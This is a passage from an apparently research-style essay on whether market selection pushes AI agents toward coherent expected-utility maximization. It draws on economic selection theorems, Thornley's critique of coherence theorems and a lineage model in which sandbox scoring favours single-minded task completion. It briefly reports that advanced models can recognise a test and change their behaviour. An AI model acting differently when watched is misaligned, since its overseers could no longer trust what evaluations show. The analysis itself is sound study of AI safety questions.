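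To rule out such differences, we need to know how the mechanism works in the real market. But if we knew that fully, we would not need the experiment. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with research on language models in mind.

Steel's solution is to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxins, mold poisons that cause cancer in rats but, as far as researchers found, not in mice. A trial on people would have been unethical, and many people who had been exposed also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. So researchers compared how the three species process the poisons. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poisons very effectively while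 rats and humans did not, which made rats the better guide to humans. Late stages are especially useful to compare because any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

We can trace the argument for coherence in the same way. An agent has circular preferences, an exploiter finds them, the agent loses money, its owner notices, and the owner replaces it with a copy of a more coherent agent. The last two steps are worth checking in the real market. If a loss of a few cents per job doesn't show up in a firm's cost reports, the firm won't notice it or replace the agent because of it, however realistic the simulated exploiters were.

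Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method helps much with forecasts. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining cancers that had already occurred in people who had been exposed. A forecaster often has no such data. If bed nets have prevented malaria in one region, a forecaster can't tell from the records of a region that has never had them whether people there will sleep under them or use them for fishing. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for instance by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes, and asking people what they would do with a net, though their answers may be unreliable.

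Both suggestions suit AI agents fairly well. A firm can run an exact copy of a deployed agent in a laboratory and offer it the dean's trades. That copy resembles the deployed agent more closely than human cells in a dish resemble a human being. Researchers can also ask managers what makes them replace an agent. Neither method would show what happens once most customers are agents too.

Even a correctly traced mechanism may not last. Steel cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. At first nearly everyone gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, and they came to prefer renting machines to hiring their poorer neighbors. Wages fell, and the wealthy cut back on the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure workers for the next harvest. Even a perfect study of the village before the project could have given a bad forecast,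 because the project changed the relationships the study described. Widespread use of AI agents could change a market as much.

### Experiments that need not resemble the world

Many experiments don't need to resemble a real setting. The psychologist Douglas Mook (1983) argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* that critics often fault laboratory studies for not generalizing to real settings, even when they weren't designed to. Researchers may want to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. Pilgrim and colleagues defend their minimal market in a similar way.

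Mook adds that artificiality can strengthen a conclusion. Selection changed even the arithmetic sellers, which had no information about the payment rules, so AI agents don't have to understand a market before it can shape them.

His defense also suggests a use for deliberately biased simulations. Researchers could fill a market with exploiters, give every agent plenty of time to think, and see whether coherent agents take over. Because this setup favors coherent agents, a takeover would teach us little about ordinary markets, but their failure to take over would seriously weaken the case for a strong pressure toward coherence elsewhere.

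None of this helps with claims about the size of an effect. *Unjustified generalization*, a commentary on social psychology, accepts that existence proofs are useful but points out that they can't establish how much of a real phenomenon a cause explains. It discusses stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. The effect appears to shrink as the experiments more closely resemble real high-stakes tests. Researchers could look for the same pattern in selection experiments by making a simulated market more realistic in steps.

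### How far to trust simulations built on language models

Recent reviews are pessimistic about simulations that use language models. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, argue that these models revive doubts about whether simulated societies match real ones, and that such doubts had already limited the use of these simulations in social science. *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) finds no consensus on how to validate them and warns that people may rely on untested simulators for high-stakes decisions. It calls for shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible tests. Formal analysis of external validity is also uncommon in experiments on people. Egami and Hartman found it in only 11% of the experimental studies that a leading political science journal published from 2015 to 2019.

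Much of this criticism concerns models that stand in for people. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* that language models give less weight to losses than humans do and discount future rewards more steeply. These faults are serious in a simulated shopper but matter less when the target is a population of AI agents, because a simulated refund agent can run on the same model, prompt and tools as the deployed one. They remain serious wherever a model plays the human customers or owners who decide which agents survive. Wang and colleagues also note that advanced models can recognize a test and change their behavior, which would be a problem even with an exact copy of a deployed agent.

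Adding detail to a simulation does not reliably make its results apply to a real market. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that as a simulation grows more complex, it may look more like real systems in general while becoming harder to calibrate to any particular one. In the invented market, realistic product pages and chatty customers would not help a forecaster who had assumed the wrong share of exploiters.

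Some researchers claim less for their simulations. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate six AI developers that compete for customers over 40 rounds, and call the result a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor". In their simulation, keeping the details of public tests secret brought developers' scores closer to customers' satisfaction for most tests, but widened the gap for a few. The researchers base claims about direction and order on many runs with simple rule-following actors, and use the fewer, more expensive runs with language models mainly to read the actors' reasoning.

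Reid and colleagues propose a numerical correction instead. Their advice is for organizations that control all the agents in a system, so it concerns failures more than competition. If agents fail at rate p in simulation, the organization should plan for a rate of p × n, where n is a safety factor that increases as the simulation becomes less trustworthy. With a simulated failure rate of 2% and a factor of 5, it would plan for 10%.

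This is a sensible habit for someone deciding how much insurance to buy, but it has limits. If no run fails, the product is zero whatever the factor. A hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, so it would be safer to multiply that upper limit. Choosing n also takes judgment. In the invented market, dividing the simulated advantage of 7.6 points by 19 gives exactly the right answer when exploiters are in 20% of encounters, but nobody would pick 19 without already knowing that share. A positive factor can correct the size of an effect but not its direction, so it can't turn the 7.6-point advantage into the 0.8-point loss that occurs when exploiters are in 10% of encounters.

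In addition to using the factor, Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to an isolated test with realistic constraints, then to a small pilot under close supervision, and then to full deployment with monitoring. Each stage checks the assumptions of the one before, and a discrepancy is a reason to investigate before going further. A pilot can mislead too, because close supervision may hide problems that appear once it is relaxed.

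## Does economic theory say that competition favors coherent maximizers?

Simulations differ from real markets in many ways, and a forecaster needs a theory of competition to know which differences could change the outcome. Economists have been developing such a theory since 1950, though for firms and investors rather than AI agents. In their models, competition generally favors agents that have accurate beliefs and reinvest enough of what they earn. Coherence helps in some models and makes no difference in others, and in a few the maximizers die out.

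### Survivors that look like maximizers

Economists around 1950 usually assumed that firms maximize profits, and critics objected that managers know too little to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted the objection. Under uncertainty, every action has a range of possible profits. If one action has a higher average profit and another has a smaller spread, it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. But an economist can still predict which firms will last, because those that make money survive, whatever their reasons for acting.

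Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road can predict where people will still be driving in a few days, and an onlooker might call those drivers wise. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, a different group will look wise, although nobody has changed route.

Luck can also produce long winning records. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's age is therefore poor evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took.

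*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that natural selection justifies treating firms as profit maximizers. Alchian set a weaker condition for survival. A firm needs only positive profits, which it can earn by being better than its actual rivals: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". So if no firm in the market maximizes profit, competition can't select one that does.

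Friedman's version can also fail when prices change, because the rule that earns the most at today's prices may earn less once it has spread and changed them. In a model that Blume and Easley published in 2002, only profit maximizers can persist if the market settles down. But the market may not settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the meantime.

The arithmetic sellers, which had no information about the payment rules, behaved as Alchian would expect. We can infer little from their success about what they would do elsewhere, just as we can't infer that a driver can read a map because he happened to pick the road with gasoline.

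### Two bettors

Investors are easier to analyze than firms. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 in every period. One ticket pays $1 if the event happens, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Two bettors reinvest all their wealth each period, dividing it between the tickets in proportion to the probabilities they believe. The accurate bettor puts 70% on the event, while a rival who believes the probability is 0.6 puts 60% on it.

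Both pay the same prices, so prices cancel out when we compare them. When the event happens, the accurate bettor's wealth relative to the rival's is multiplied by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. When it doesn't happen, the ratio is multiplied by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.1079 − 0.0863 = 0.0216.

The rival therefore falls behind by about 0.0216 nats (units of natural logarithm), or roughly 2%, each period. At that rate, the gap becomes hundredfold (ln 100 ≈ 4.605 nats) after about 213 periods.

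Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, give the general rule. If state s has probability q_s and a trader always puts a fraction α_s of its wealth on that state, its long-run disadvantage against a trader who knows the probabilities is the relative entropy

I(α) = Σ_s q_s · ln(q_s / α_s).

A trader's relative entropy is zero only if the trader's fractions match the true probabilities. Among traders with fixed rules, the one with the lowest relative entropy ends up with all the wealth.

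The rival in this example is coherent, because its beliefs obey the laws of probability and it maximizes expected utility given those beliefs. It loses because its beliefs are wrong. We can add a third bettor who knows that the probability is 0.7 but has circular preferences, like the candidate with the three job contracts, and loses 1% of its wealth every period to somebody like the dean. This lowers its growth rate by −ln(0.99), or about 0.010 nats a period, which is less than half the reduction caused by the rival's mistaken belief. The exploited bettor will therefore drive the coherent one out of the market. Selection in this model acts on the total rate of loss, whether the loss comes from incoherence or from mistaken beliefs.

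### What the market selection theorems prove

Economists have extended this reasoning to traders who decide how much to save as well as what to buy. The clearest results hold in complete markets, where traders can buy or sell a claim on every future event that matters to them. Results also depend on each trader's discount factor, the weight it gives to consumption in the next period relative to consumption now. A patient trader can outlast a better forecaster by saving more.

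In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni showed that in one kind of complete market, if all traders are equally patient and some have accurate expectations, only those with accurate expectations survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to a much wider class of economies, where a trader's survival depends only on its discount factor and its beliefs.

The proof depends on what traders are willing to sell. A trader who is sure that an event has a probability of 0.6 is also sure that the event will happen 60% of the time in the long run. The trader therefore believes it is impossible for the event to happen 70% of the time, and will sell everything they would own in that future to consume more in others. In a complete market, they can make that sale. If the true probability is 0.7, that future occurs and the trader has nothing left.

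Attitudes toward risk don't affect survival in these economies. A cautious trader and a bold one with the same beliefs and patience both survive, so we can learn little from a trader's survival about what it wants. The theorems also assume that every trader maximizes expected utility. They can therefore show which maximizers survive, but not that competition turns other agents into maximizers.

Blume and Easley's earlier model, from 1992, does include traders who follow arbitrary rules. The trader whose rule gives the highest expected growth in their share of total wealth wins. A trader achieves this by saving at least as much as anyone else and dividing their savings according to the true probabilities, as the accurate bettor did. A patient maximizer of the logarithm of consumption would do the same. But maximizers with other utility functions may invest differently, and traders whose rules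 no rational agent would choose can drive them out.

In incomplete markets, where traders cannot bet on everything, accurate beliefs may not be enough for a trader to survive. Suppose some traders are overly optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Accurate traders may respond by consuming more now and saving less, which is the best choice by their own standards. Because they save less, they eventually disappear from the market while the optimists survive.

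There are complications even in complete markets. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) studies traders who estimate the economy's growth partly from a public signal. If some trust the signal too much and others too little, the survivor can be a trader who wrongly dismisses it as noise. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems, which gave a condition for a trader to vanish when traders both learn and differ in patience.

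Most work that companies give to AI agents takes place in settings far from a complete market. A shop cannot buy a contract that pays out if its refund agent has misjudged a customer, so no better-informed trader can take money from the shop by betting against that judgment. The agent's errors cost the shop only the money it mistakenly refunds, and the theorems don't show whether that loss is enough to eliminate the agent.

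### Learning to bet

The bettors had fixed beliefs, but AI agents learn. Easley and colleagues compare two ways of learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. A no-regret learner adjusts its investments according to their past returns, and may have no theory of how the world works. Its regret is the gap between the log growth of its wealth and what the best fixed investment, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved. Its average regret per period goes to zero over time.

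In these markets, the logarithm of two traders' wealth ratio equals the difference in their regrets plus a constant for their starting wealth. A trader therefore survives if and only if its regret stays within a fixed distance of every competitor's.

A Bayesian does very well by this test if the true probability is among the few it considers. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Its wealth is the average of what three bettors with those fixed beliefs would have, so it always has at least a third as much as a bettor who knew from the start that 0.7 was right. A good no-regret learner's regret grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of time, but without limit, so the learner's share of the market shrinks to nothing.

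The result reverses if the Bayesian's list omits the truth, even if the nearest hypothesis is only slightly wrong. The Bayesian then becomes certain of that hypothesis and falls behind at a steady rate, so any no-regret learner will eventually drive it out of the market. For example, with 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 on the list, it settles on 0.8 and falls behind an agent that knows the truth by about 0.028 nats a period.

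Easley and colleagues simulated this case for a million steps. During the first 10,000 steps, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time, but later its opponent held almost all of it. However, they had included the right hypothesis, 0.7, among the opponent's options but not the Bayesian's, so the run mainly shows how omitting it hurts an agent.

Small errors in updating are just as harmful. A Bayesian that randomly gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight never settles on the truth, even if the errors average zero. A Bayesian may also become so certain of one probability that it takes very long to recover when the true value changes. To remedy this, the researchers add a little weight to every hypothesis after each update, so that none becomes negligible. Another strategy starts out Bayesian but switches to a no-regret strategy if it falls too far behind.

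The Bayesian investor is the closest thing in economics to a textbook coherent maximizer, and its survival depends on whether the hypotheses it considers include the right one. That condition is easy to meet in a simulation with a few fixed rules, but in a market where customers and products keep changing, the same agent could lose to a less principled learner.

Easley and colleagues also point out that their results depend on wealth compounding. In an auction or a retail market, a slow learner may earn a modest profit every period and never face extinction. But wealth compounds there too if past profits determine future budgets. Copying could have a similar effect on AI agents if owners copy each agent in proportion to how well it has done.

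### How maximizers can die out

A firm can also fail because it maximizes something other than its chance of survival. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999), whose results Blume and Easley summarize, studied firms that maximize the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners, with later dividends counting for less. Such a firm keeps its reserves below some limit and pays out the rest, so a run of losses will eventually exhaust them.

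For example, suppose a firm gains $1 with probability 0.6 and loses $1 with probability 0.4, and pays out everything above a reserve of $10. Ten losses in a row will always bankrupt it. The probability of such a run is only about 1 in 10,000, but one will eventually happen, so the firm is certain to fail. A firm that starts with $10 and the same odds but never pays a dividend gives its owners nothing, but its probability of ever failing is only (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or 1.7%. Both firms may be perfectly coherent, but selection favors the one whose goal happens to keep it solvent.

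Maximizers face another danger when they all reach the same conclusion. In *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, Kuhle (2015) imagines passengers choosing between two ferries, one well maintained and the other leaking. Every rational passenger boards the well-maintained ferry, while irrational passengers board either. If the well-maintained ferry sinks, all the rational passengers die, but some irrational ones survive unless both ferries sink.

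In Kuhle's model, firms choose between two technologies every period. Technology A is the right choice with probability P, above one half, and firms that choose wrongly disappear. Rational firms always choose A, so the whole group survives t periods with probability Pᵗ. If P is 0.9, the probability that they survive 50 periods is about 0.5%. Among firms that choose at random, some always survive.

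This last claim holds only for an infinite population, because nothing in the basic model replaces the firms that fail. If 1,000 firms choose by tossing a coin, about half fail each period, and about one is left after ten periods. The rational group also lasts ten periods on average.

The argument is stronger when survivors multiply and refill the market. A lineage, meaning all the agents descended by copying from one ancestor, then grows the way a bettor's wealth does when the bettor reinvests any winnings. If all its members choose A, a single unlucky period wipes it out. The fastest-growing lineage has 90% of its members choose A and 10% choose B. Companies could easily run thousands of copies of one AI agent that all make the same choice, so an event that hits every copy at once could eliminate them all, however good each choice was.

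This danger does not rule out coherent agents. An agent that cared more about its lineage than its own survival would want one copy in ten to choose B. A population can also hedge if its members differ. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) gives an example in which a safe option yields one offspring and a risky option yields either 4 or 0.25, with equal probability and the same result for everyone who chooses it. If all agents play safe, the population stays constant. If all take the risk, the long-run growth factor per generation is √(4 × 0.25) = 1, which is no better. If half choose each option, the average number of offspring is either 2.5 or 0.625, and the long-run growth factor is √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25.

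Each agent could achieve the same thing by tossing a coin, but it would then strictly prefer the coin toss to both options, and no expected-utility maximizer can have that preference. Heller and Nehama instead propose a population of maximizers with different attitudes to risk. The gain depends on restoring the mixture every generation. If each copy inherited its parent's attitude exactly, the cautious and bold lineages would each have a long-run growth factor of 1, and the gain would disappear. If the mixture is restored, competition between populations would favor those with many different utility functions over those with only one.

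Less rational agents can also survive because they benefit from the rational ones. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, models a market with disciplined traders and traders who follow emotion or rules of thumb. Disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes, so they do best when they are rare. The others benefit from the disciplined traders, who keep prices sensible and make it easy to buy and sell. The share of disciplined traders settles at

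x* = [(a + b − c) − (κ_R − κ_N)] / (b + d),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1 and that b + d is positive. Here a and c are the baseline returns of the disciplined and undisciplined traders, b and d are the benefits each group gets from the other, and κ_R and κ_N are their costs.

In Zhang's numerical example, a, b and c are 1, d is 0.6, κ_R is 0.4 and κ_N is zero, so disciplined traders make up 37.5% of the market. If AI made disciplined trading free, their share would rise to 62.5%. The other traders would disappear only if disciplined trading cost at least 0.6 less than their own approach.

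The outcome changes if the two groups harm each other, which Zhang suggests could happen when many traders use similar data and models. Whichever group starts above a threshold then takes over completely. Zhang assumes these effects instead of deriving them from how traders set prices, and has not tested the model on data. The model therefore supports the claim that selection can preserve imperfect rationality, but leaves open how often this happens.

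### Must an agent maximize to avoid exploitation?

The market models mostly assume that agents have utility functions. The money pump is supposed to explain why they would, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes this in *there are no coherence theorems*. He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk choosing a dominated strategy. The result people cite most often, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

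- Completeness: for any prospects X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when both come with an equal chance of some third prospect Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

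The theorem is not about losing money. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent loses money by violating an axiom, but they need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks they fail for the completeness axiom.

An agent with incomplete preferences has what Thornley calls preferential gaps. Suppose it must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap. No single utility function can represent such preferences, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the egg with the extra dollar would have more utility than the album.

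A dealer might try to exploit the gap. The agent holds the egg plus a dollar and swaps it for the album, since it has no preference between them. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar. But its preferences didn't require either trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It can still take the album, but it will then refuse the egg without the dollar. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, this policy protects it from every such money pump without making it act against its preferences.

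Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a dealer could always swap goods across the gap in whichever direction completes the pump. That would establish completeness, and the complete class theorem would then show that a policy avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. Thornley answered that his policy blocks the swaps and that the theorem already assumes complete preferences. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that isn't dominated and doesn't look like a maximizer. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, wanted the example to be economically useful as well. It is fair to complain that Thornley's example remained abstract, but several readers pointed out that human preferences seem to be incomplete.

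Charlie Steiner made a different objection, that an agent that stays consistent with its past choices will come to look, from outside, as if it had complete preferences. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but said it might take a very long time or never happen. Until then, the agent's behavior would depend on the order in which its options had come up.

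Thornley's policy also requires an agent to remember its past choices, as one reader noted. An AI agent that starts every session afresh cannot recall what it turned down before, so a dealer could exploit it by offering the first swap on Monday and the second on Tuesday. A firm could fix this cheaply by giving the agent a log of past offers. Competition might then favor agents with better records without removing their preferential gaps.

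Thornley has become less sure that advanced AI agents would know their future offers, and without that knowledge a money pump may give them reason to have transitive preferences. He has also accepted that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can might end up with something close to a maximizer. But his main target is the claim that an agent that doesn't start out as a maximizer will have to become one. His argument against this claim seems sound, because an agent can avoid the losses by changing its policy without changing its preferences.

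### When theory predicts coherence

Taken together, these results give competition a good chance of making agents more coherent when:

- incoherence costs an agent something that selection counts, such as money or customers;
- gains compound, through reinvestment or through copying;
- some agents are already coherent, have accurate beliefs, and have goals that lead them to reinvest;
- coherence costs less than the losses it prevents;
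- conditions stay stable long enough for small advantages to add up, and no single shock can remove all the coherent agents.

The asset-market models are the best-developed theory of market selection, but they largely leave out the first condition. Their traders take prices as given, and nobody looks for one particular trader's circular preferences, so no one plays the dean's role.

Even when all five conditions hold, the survivors may be coherent only in the choices that affect their survival. In the models with saving, a trader's survival depends on how much it saves and how it invests, not on how it spends the rest. It could buy a sailing boat, sell it at a loss to buy a mountain cabin, then sell the cabin at a loss to buy another boat, and still last as long as its rivals if it saved as much and bet as accurately as they did. Accurate beliefs help an agent predict the results of its actions,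 and an agent with several conflicting motives can use them as well as an agent with one goal.

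## What does a fixed measure of success do to the result?

Most selection experiments reward the same thing in every round, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in both of their arithmetic markets. Real owners' priorities change more often. The owner of a refund agent may want quick settlements in most months but strict checks in the month after a regulator complains.

Kuhle showed how a single bad period can remove a whole group of firms that make the same choice. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. In its model, an environment that never changes what it rewards favors single-minded behavior more than one that does, even when the agents are otherwise identical.

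### Two actions and a shared state

In each generation, all the copies in an agent's lineage face the same situation, and each copy takes one of two actions. The task action completes the job, while the conduct action follows a rule that conflicts with completing it. For instance, an assistant asked for a confidential document can send it or withhold it. Humans then reward the task action in a "task state" and the conduct action in a "conduct state", and the state is the same for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m copies for the next generation, and the others produce none.

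Let p be the probability of a task state and f the share of the lineage that takes the task action. The lineage grows by a factor of mf in a task state and m(1 − f) in a conduct state. Because growth compounds, the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

log m + p · log f + (1 − p) · log(1 − f).

The best f is where the derivative is zero:

p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0, so p(1 − f) = (1 − p)f, and therefore f = p.

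The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. The fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as humans reward it, a rule called probability matching. The accurate bettor followed the same rule with dollars instead of copies. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper, shows that the growth a lineage loses by departing from this rule is a relative entropy, the same quantity used to rank the traders of Easley and colleagues.

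Brennan and colleagues illustrate the rule with an example in which the task state occurs in 80% of generations. A copy that always takes the task action is rewarded 80% of the time, while a copy in a matching lineage is rewarded only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The table follows four lineages that each start with 100 copies, with m = 2. The third column assumes ten generations with eight task states and two conduct states, in any order, and the last column assumes ten task states.

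| Share taking the task action | Chance that a copy earns the reward (p = 0.8) | Copies after 8 task and 2 conduct states | Copies after 10 task states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 68% | 687 | 10,995 |
| 95% | 77% | 170 | 61,311 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 | 102,400 |

Members of the task-only lineage have the best individual odds, but the lineage dies out at the first conduct state, which occurs after 1/(1 − p) = 5 generations on average.

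The last column describes what Brennan and colleagues call a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. There p is 1, so the best f is also 1, and every copy diverted to the conduct action slows its lineage down. The lineage that does best in the sandbox finishes last in the changing environment.

### What the sandbox selects

A sandbox can have this effect quickly. Brennan and colleagues show that if a population starts with many lineages whose fixed values of f are spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection moves the average f to (1 + k)/(2 + n) after n generations, k of which were task states. After 25 task states in a row, the average is 26/27, or 96%. If five of the 25 had been conduct states, it would be 21/27, or 78%.

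The survivors need not be coherent maximizers. Like the arithmetic markets, the sandbox selects only on what agents do, so an agent that cares only about the task spreads no faster than one with a simple reflex or one with a dozen motives that all happen to favor the task there.

In the changing environment, even an agent that cares about both objectives can die out. If it combines them into one score and always takes the action with the higher score, it will always act the same way in the same situation. The first time humans reward the other action there, its lineage leaves no copies. The lineage dies out because its choice never varies, so a second objective helps only if the copies sometimes act on it. A textbook expected-utility maximizer makes the same choice in the same situation unless it is exactly indifferent, so this version of the model selects against it.

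Choosing with some randomness avoids extinction, but giving the objectives fixed weights causes another problem. Brennan and colleagues study an agent that weights the task and the rule this way and is more likely to take whichever action scores higher. If the task has any weight, an urgent enough request makes the agent almost certain to send the document, even where humans never reward sending it. They acknowledge that this result applies to one family of simple weighted scores, and that a more flexible single objective could avoid it.

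The way an agent learns can also make it single-minded. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in a changing environment with 144 situations. Some learned to predict which action humans would reward, and others learned to repeat whatever had earned them a reward. A network that predicted rewards and kept training on its whole history came close to matching. Those that repeated rewarded actions moved toward always taking the more frequently rewarded action, which is best for an individual copy but fatal for a lineage. A population of agents could therefore be single-minded because of how developers trained them, before any market had selected among them.

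### How far the model reaches

The case for matching depends on all copies facing the same state, a condition that *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), another companion paper, calls systematic risk. A platform creates this risk when it changes its rules for all agents. Customers who each judge their own agent do not create it, because a lineage with thousands of copies will please some customers in every generation.

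With independent judgments, the lineage grows by about m[0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)] each generation. This increases with f, so the lineage that always takes the task action wins, with a factor of 0.8m against 0.68m for the matching one. The best share depends on how often the state is common. It is 80% if the state is always common, 88% if it is common half the time, and 97% if it is common in one generation out of ten. Even a few common shocks rule out a pure strategy in the long run, though the lineage they favor still looks nearly pure.

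The result also depends on the penalty for choosing wrongly. In the basic model, a copy that breaks a rule in a conduct state leaves no copies. If it leaves 10% of the copies it otherwise would have, the best share of task actions rises from 80% to 89%. At 20% or more, always taking the task action is optimal. Most real penalties are probably milder than extinction. A firm whose agent breaks a platform's rule might lose one account and keep using the agent elsewhere. In that case, a changing environment protects against single-mindedness much less than the basic model suggests.

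Leniency can also favor following the rule. If a lineage loses only half its copies when it refuses a rewarded task, but still loses all of them when it breaks the rule, the best lineage always follows the rule as long as humans reward the task no more than half the time.

The copies in the model know the situation but must act before they learn the state. If they knew in advance which action humans would reward, they would all take it. With p at 0.8, their lineage would then grow by the full factor m in every generation, compared with a long-run average of about 0.61m for a matching lineage. Hedging helps only because the copies can't predict the state, so better forecasters would have less reason to hedge.

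A varying measure of success, as in a changing market, could remove one kind of maximizer and favor another, if agents are good enough at predicting what will be rewarded. An agent that always does whatever is about to be rewarded makes choices that fit a single goal, earning the reward, even though it isn't devoted to the task or to the rule. In a sandbox, it behaves exactly like an agent devoted to the task. In a changing environment, the devoted agent dies out and the reward-seeker thrives.

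### Is the lineage a maximizer?

Someone who expects coherence to win might say that the matching lineage is itself a maximizer. It divides its choices between the two actions in exactly the proportion that maximizes expected log growth. Brennan and colleagues agree that both behaviors come from optimization, and attribute the difference to the objective and the unit of selection.

The mathematics supports this, but a customer deals with a single copy from the lineage. Given the same request in the same circumstances, one copy would send the document and another would withhold it. A ranking that puts one outcome strictly above the other can't explain both choices. Indifference could explain them, but an indifferent copy would have no reason to keep to 80%. No copy needs to know about the lineage's growth, either. The 80% share may be common only because lineages with other shares fell behind.

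An experiment could distinguish a lineage whose members pursue its growth from one that has only been shaped by selection. Researchers could tell the copies that humans will reward the two actions equally often from now on. Copies that aimed at the lineage's growth would immediately switch to an even split, while copies that had only inherited a tendency would keep the old split until selection or further training changed it. The safety argument about coherent maximizers concerns agents that aim at growth, since they would carry that aim into situations that selection had never tested. Calling every successful lineage a maximizer makes the prediction true by definition, so it is of little use for predicting how any agent will behave in a new situation.

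### Goals that switch

Brennan and colleagues' model has only two actions, so it can't show how a fixed measure affects an agent's internal organization. Simulated evolution of circuits offers some evidence. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that networks evolving toward a fixed goal became non-modular, meaning they didn't divide into nearly independent parts. When the goal kept switching between problems with shared sub-problems, modular networks evolved.

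*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes an example with logic circuits. The fixed goal was to compute "(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)", where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Evolution typically produced a compact, tangled circuit, which had ten gates in this example. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this formula and the same one with OR in place of AND. Evolution then typically produced a slightly larger circuit with three distinct parts, or modules. Two computed the XORs, and evolution rewired the third each time the goal changed. When the goal switched between unrelated formulas, evolution usually made no progress and produced no modules.

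Suppose a device computes its output as a times its first input plus b times its second. The goal is an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, so a + b = 1. Large weights carry a penalty proportional to a² + b². The solution with the smallest penalty is a = b = ½, which has half the penalty of a = 1 and b = 0. While this goal stays fixed, the two inputs are always equal, so nothing favors a device that treats them separately, and the penalty favors one that mixes them. Now add a second goal, an output of 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, so that a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both equations. As the goals alternate, evolution moves toward this unmixed solution, and if the alternation stops, it returns to a mixed one.

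It seems partly plausible that this also applies to an agent's motives. A fixed measure of success might merge them into one, while a changing measure might keep them separate, as in a shard-like agent. For example, if polite customers were always the ones who deserved refunds, a refund agent could respond to a blend of politeness and merit without doing any worse. Only a change in its customers would favor separating the two.

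But a modular system can still be coherent, meaning that its choices fit one goal. A car's engine and brakes are separate, yet both serve the same driver. A network without separate modules could also be incoherent, with circular preferences. The switching circuits suggest another possibility, because their XOR parts stayed the same while the part that combined them changed with the goal. The closest equivalent would be an AI agent with stable skills controlled by its current instructions, which would have neither one lasting goal nor a set of competing motives.

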